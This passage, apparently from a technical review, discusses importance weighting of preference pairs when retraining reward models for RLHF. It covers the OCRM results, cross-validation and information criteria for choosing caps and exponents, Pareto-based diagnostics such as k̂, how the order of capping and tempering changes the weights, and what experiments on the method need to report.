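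Two other results fit the view that the weights have little effect, although neither settles the question. OCRM kept its advantage over PPO when Ackermann and colleagues cut the preference dataset to as few as 25,000 pairs. Such a cut should hurt most when the weights are very unequal, since nearly equal weights discard almost no data. They also tried retraining after every 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 responses. Frequent retraining keeps the weights closest to the current policy, yet retraining every 100,000 responses gave the best final score, and retraining every 10,000 did significantly worse. They attribute this to the value function being inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset. The number of stages, m, mattered more than any weight setting. In a single run, the win rate rose from 68.6% at m = 2 to 74.4% at m = 4, and then only to 74.9% at m = 5.

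### Follow-up work and the cost of a control

Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, a method that leaves the reward model unchanged. During reinforcement learning, it reduces the influence of any response whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. They classify OCRM as a method that changes reward model training, and report that developers can combine SignCert-PO with such methods. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama also co-authored this paper, so it is not an independent test of OCRM.

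Ackermann and colleagues released their code with the paper in July 2025, and it would need few changes to run the missing control, which retrains the reward model without weights. On eight A100 GPUs, a full run with m = 3 took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO. Each retraining took about 10 minutes to calculate the weights and another 42 to train the reward model. The control would take about ten and a half hours per seed, or about 32 hours for three seeds.

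## Choosing the settings and checking the weights

A developer has to pick a cap or an exponent before training the reward model. The best setting gives the lowest loss on pairs from the target policy π, but the only labeled pairs come from the data policy μ. The ordinary loss on held-out pairs from μ is a poor basis for choosing, because unweighted training already minimizes that loss.

### Cross-validation with importance weights

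The paper in which Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a line to a curve also introduced importance-weighted cross-validation, a method for choosing the exponent. For reward models it works as follows:

1. Split the labeled pairs into k parts, keeping pairs with the same prompt together.
2. For each candidate setting, train k reward models with that setting's weights, leaving out a different part each time.
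3. Compute each model's loss on the part it did not see, and multiply each pair's loss by the raw importance weight w, whatever setting the training used.
4. Average the results and choose the setting with the lowest average.

The score of a setting is (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i of a model trained without that pair. Because pair i is not in that model's training data, the average of wᵢℓᵢ over pairs from μ equals the average of ℓᵢ over pairs from π. If each part holds a single pair, the expected score is exactly the expected loss under π of a model trained on n − 1 pairs. The proof holds for any loss, model or training method, so a developer can use the same score to compare caps, exponents and numbers of epochs.

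Sugiyama and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems, repeating each 1,000 times. They chose among exponents from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table shows the average test error for each way of choosing the exponent.

| Problem | Exponent chosen with the true test error | Importance-weighted cross-validation | Ordinary cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to a curve (squared error) | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.356 |
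| Two-class classification (error rate) | 9.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% |

The gains were smaller on real data. In eight of 14 recordings of brain signals from five people, some exponent above 0 would have beaten unweighted training. Choosing the exponent by importance-weighted cross-validation beat unweighted training in five recordings and did worse in one. In the recording with the largest estimated shift, an exponent of 0.2 would have lowered the error from 21.3% to 20.0%, but the method chose 0. The test sets had only 30 to 126 examples each, so a gap of one or two percentage points reflects only a few examples.

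### Why the score is as noisy as the weights

The cross-validation score is an importance-weighted average, so it has the same variance that the cap or exponent is meant to control. If a developer holds out a tenth of 278,496 pairs, the 27,850 held-out pairs have an ESS of about 500 under the lognormal model with a drift of 1 nat per response, which may be enough to separate a good exponent from a bad one. At 5 nats, 48% of π's pairs have weights above 27,850, so a few heavily weighted pairs determine which setting scores best. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased score does not guarantee a good choice, because the score still varies between datasets.

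Scoring every setting on the same held-out pairs cancels some of the noise, because only the differences between the models' losses matter. But each difference is still multiplied by its importance weight w.

Capping or tempering the validation weights would reduce the noise, but the score would then estimate the loss on a different distribution. If the validation weights are w^0.3, that is the intermediate distribution for η = 0.3. With plenty of data and a misspecified reward model, the training exponent that does best on that distribution is 0.3, so the developer's choice of validation weights determines which exponent is selected.

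The method is also slow. Ackermann and colleagues needed 42 minutes per reward model. At that rate, ten-fold cross-validation of five settings would take 35 hours, and using a single held-out set would take 3.5 hours. Either procedure would have to be repeated whenever the policy changes.

### Shimodaira's information criterion

Shimodaira's criterion needs only one fit per setting and no held-out data. It starts from the importance-weighted loss on the training pairs, which is too low because the parameters were fitted to those same pairs, and adds an estimate of the shortfall. For training weights w^η, and up to a constant factor, the criterion is

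(1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̂) + (1/n) tr(J H⁻¹),

where θ̂ are the fitted parameters, J is the average of w^(1+η) g gᵀ, g is the gradient of a pair's loss, H is the average of w^η times the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The correction accounts for each pair's effect on the fit. A pair shifts the fitted parameters by an amount proportional to w^η g, which lowers its own contribution to the first term. That contribution has weight w, so the correction contains the factor w^(1+η). If all weights are 1 and the model is correct, J equals H, the trace is the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to Akaike's information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models.

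The raw weights appear in the first term, and J contains an even higher power of them, so the criterion is no steadier than cross-validation. The criterion also assumes far more data than parameters and a single well-defined minimum. A reward model with a billion parameters, trained on a few hundred thousand pairs, meets neither assumption. A developer could still apply the criterion to the last layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen.

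### Tuning with labels from the target policy

Ackermann and colleagues could compare values of η directly because the gold reward model scored every finished policy. In deployment, the equivalent would be to ask people to judge the new policy's responses, but importance weighting is supposed to avoid collecting those labels. The 2026 sweep of caps in ad evaluation also used a simulator in which the true values were known.

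Picking the best of several gold scores also exaggerates the gain. For OCRM at m = 2, the standard deviation between seeds is 2.9 points. With that much variation, if five settings were equally good and each had one run, the best score would on average be 3.4 points above their common mean.

A few hundred new labels can still be enough to choose between two settings, though they are far too few to retrain a reward model. Two reward models differ in accuracy only on pairs that they rank differently, so people need to label only those. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of π's pairs, and one is 2 percentage points more accurate overall. That model is then right in 60% of the disagreements, and about 200 labels are enough to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. The developer would need to sample about 2,000 pairs from π to find 200 disagreements.

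### Effective sample size and the share of the top 1%

Three diagnostics need no labels. The first is the ESS, and the second is the share of the total weight held by the heaviest 1% of pairs:

top 1% share = (sum of the largest n/100 weights) / (sum of all weights).

If all weights were equal, the 1% of pairs with the largest weights would hold 1% of the total weight. In the lognormal model their share is Φ(s − 2.33), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and s is the standard deviation of the log-weights, so it is 37% at a drift of 1 nat per response. This share is easier to interpret than the ESS, and a developer can read those pairs to see whether they contain sensible responses or degenerate text. Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed a stricter version that limits the share of the single largest weight, for example to 1%. In practice that share varies a lot from sample to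 sample.

Both numbers come only from the pairs in the dataset, so they miss heavy pairs that μ never happened to write.

### The Pareto shape estimate

The third diagnostic, k̂, uses the largest weights to judge how heavy the tail is beyond them. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. For 278,496 pairs, M is 1,583. The density of a weight y above the threshold u is

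(1/σ) (1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1),

where σ sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail. For k above 0, moments of order below 1/k are finite. The variance is therefore finite if k < 0.5, and the mean is finite if k < 1.

They consider an estimate reliable when k̂ is below

min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7),

which is 0.5 for 100 pairs, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. The limit comes from a rule of thumb that an accurate average needs roughly 10^(1/(1−k)) draws. That is 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 10 billion at 0.9. Above 0.7, bias also starts to outweigh random error, so the usual standard errors become misleading. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same limit. In the first version of the method, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) found that below about 1/3, raw, capped and smoothed weights all work well.

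The diagnostic k̂ describes how the weights behave in a sample of this size, which can be very different from their behavior as the sample size goes to infinity. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a distribution whose weights were bounded and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. In theory k is below 0 for bounded weights, but k̂ passed 0.7 as the dimension grew, and by 128 dimensions only a few points had any noticeable weight. The bound at 1,024 dimensions was about 2×10⁷⁷, far larger than any weight in the sample. Long responses behave similarly. In the lognormal model every moment is finite and the true k is 0, yet for 278,496 pairs k̂ would be roughly 0.5 at a drift of 1 nat per response and 1.3 at 5 nats.

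A low k̂ does not guarantee a reliable estimate, since Chatterjee and Diaconis constructed a distribution whose tail looks thin in a small sample but is not. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which compares approximations in Bayesian regression, notes that k̂ tends to rise with dimension and that an approximation with a large k̂ may still be useful. For a reward model, k̂ measures whether the weighted loss reliably estimates the loss under π, but a model trained on an unreliable estimate could still beat an unweighted one.

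Vehtari and colleagues also use the fitted tail to replace the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the Pareto distribution, none above the largest observed weight. This reduces the extremes without setting them all to one value or requiring a choice of cap. In their one-dimensional test, which estimated averages and did not train models, the method always had a lower error than raw weights, and it had a higher error than capping at √n times the mean weight in only one case. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022), on models built from differential equations, adds that no change to the weights can help when the two distributions are too far apart.

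### When good diagnostics mean little correction

Every one of these diagnostics looks best when the weights are equal, so strong tempering always improves them. The last column of the next table measures how much correction remains:

correction = (weighted mean of log w − plain mean of log w) / (mean of log w under π − plain mean of log w).

The first two means are taken over the dataset, and the weighted one uses the final weights. Estimating the third requires new responses from π but no labels, since the developer can compute log w for any response. The correction is 0% for unweighted data and 100% when the weighted data have the same average log-weight as responses from π. The figures assume the lognormal model, a drift of 5 nats per response and 278,496 pairs.

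| Treatment | ESS/n | Top 1% share | k̂ (approximate) | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.7% | 46% | 0.6 | 50% |
| Clipped at 10 | 1.2% | 78% | not meaningful | 59% |
| η = 0.25 | 29% | 11% | 0.27 | 25% |
| η = 0.001 | 99.998% | 1.0% | −0.1 | 0.1% |

The last row passes every check, but the reward model is trained on nearly unweighted data. Tempering multiplies the tail's k by η, so a small enough η always brings k̂ on the tempered weights below 0.7. For this reason, k̂ should also be computed on the raw weights, to show how hard the original problem was. On clipped weights, k̂ is not very informative because many of the largest weights equal the cap.

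The developer can also use new responses from π to test the condition that Beh and colleagues proved, by counting how many of π's pairs have weights above n. This takes only the time needed to generate and score the responses.

### The order of operations

Two programs with the same cap and exponent can produce different weights. The table shows a cap of 5 applied to the five pairs with log-weights −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4.

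| Steps, in order | Final weight of the last pair | Its share of the total | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temper with η = 0.5, then cap at 5 | 5 | 60% | 2.42 |
| Cap at 5, then temper with η = 0.5 | 2.24 | 40% | 3.48 |
| Divide by the mean, then cap at 5 | 4.65 | 93% | 1.15 |
| Cap at 5, then divide by the mean | 2.75 | 55% | 2.47 |

Capping the weights at c and then tempering them with exponent η is the same as tempering first and then capping at c^η. With η = 0.5, a cap of 5 before tempering is therefore equivalent to a cap of 2.24 after it, while a cap of 5 after tempering is equivalent to a cap of 25 on the raw weights. The gap widens as η shrinks, so that with η = 0.001, a cap of 5 after tempering would affect only pairs with a raw log-weight above 1,609 and would have no practical effect.

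In the third row the cap never takes effect, because dividing by the mean weight of 11.7 brings the last pair's weight below 5. A cap on normalized weights limits each weight's ratio to the mean, so the equivalent cap on raw weights changes with the dataset. The order of operations also matters for relative weights. With α = 0.9 and η = 0.25, the result cannot exceed 1.78 if the relative weight is computed first and then tempered, but it can approach 10 if the weight is tempered first.

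### What an experiment has to report

Readers cannot tell from a win rate alone whether weighting helped. They also need the distribution of the weights before and after each adjustment, in the order the program applied them. The mean, a few quantiles of the log-weights, the effective sample size (ESS), the share of total weight held by the top 1% of samples and the remaining correction would be enough. Without these numbers, readers cannot tell a strong correction from nearly equal weights. If the reward model is retrained in stages, each stage needs its own figures, because the drift grows with each stage.

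The second requirement is a control that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps everything else the same, including the resets and the KL reference. Without it, the gain could come from the retraining rather than the weights. A further control could shuffle the weights among the pairs. This keeps the ESS and the size of the gradients but breaks the link between each pair and its weight, so it tests whether the right pairs received the large weights.

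Several seeds are necessary because runs with the same settings give different results. If the standard deviation is 2.9 points, an experiment needs about nine runs of each method to detect a 4-point difference four times out of five. Three runs of each can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. Starting the weighted run and its control from the same fine-tuned model and the same preference dataset should remove part of this variation.

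The fourth requirement is the reward model's accuracy on pairs sampled from π. The weights are supposed to improve this accuracy, whereas a policy's win rate also depends on the KL penalty, the value function and the length of training. Ackermann and colleagues reported this accuracy only for their toy task, as the share of pairs that the reward model and the true reward rank the same way. If a gold reward model is available, a developer can freeze one policy, retrain the reward model at five settings with five seeds each, and have the gold reward model label fresh pairs. At 42 minutes per run, the 25 runs take about 17.5 hours and require no further reinforcement learning.

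The fresh pairs should come from the policy at the sampling temperature used during reinforcement learning, which was 0.7 for Ackermann and colleagues. They evaluated their policies at 0.01, but at that temperature a language model nearly always picks its most likely token, so two samples for the same prompt would be almost identical. Ranking them would reveal little about the reward model.
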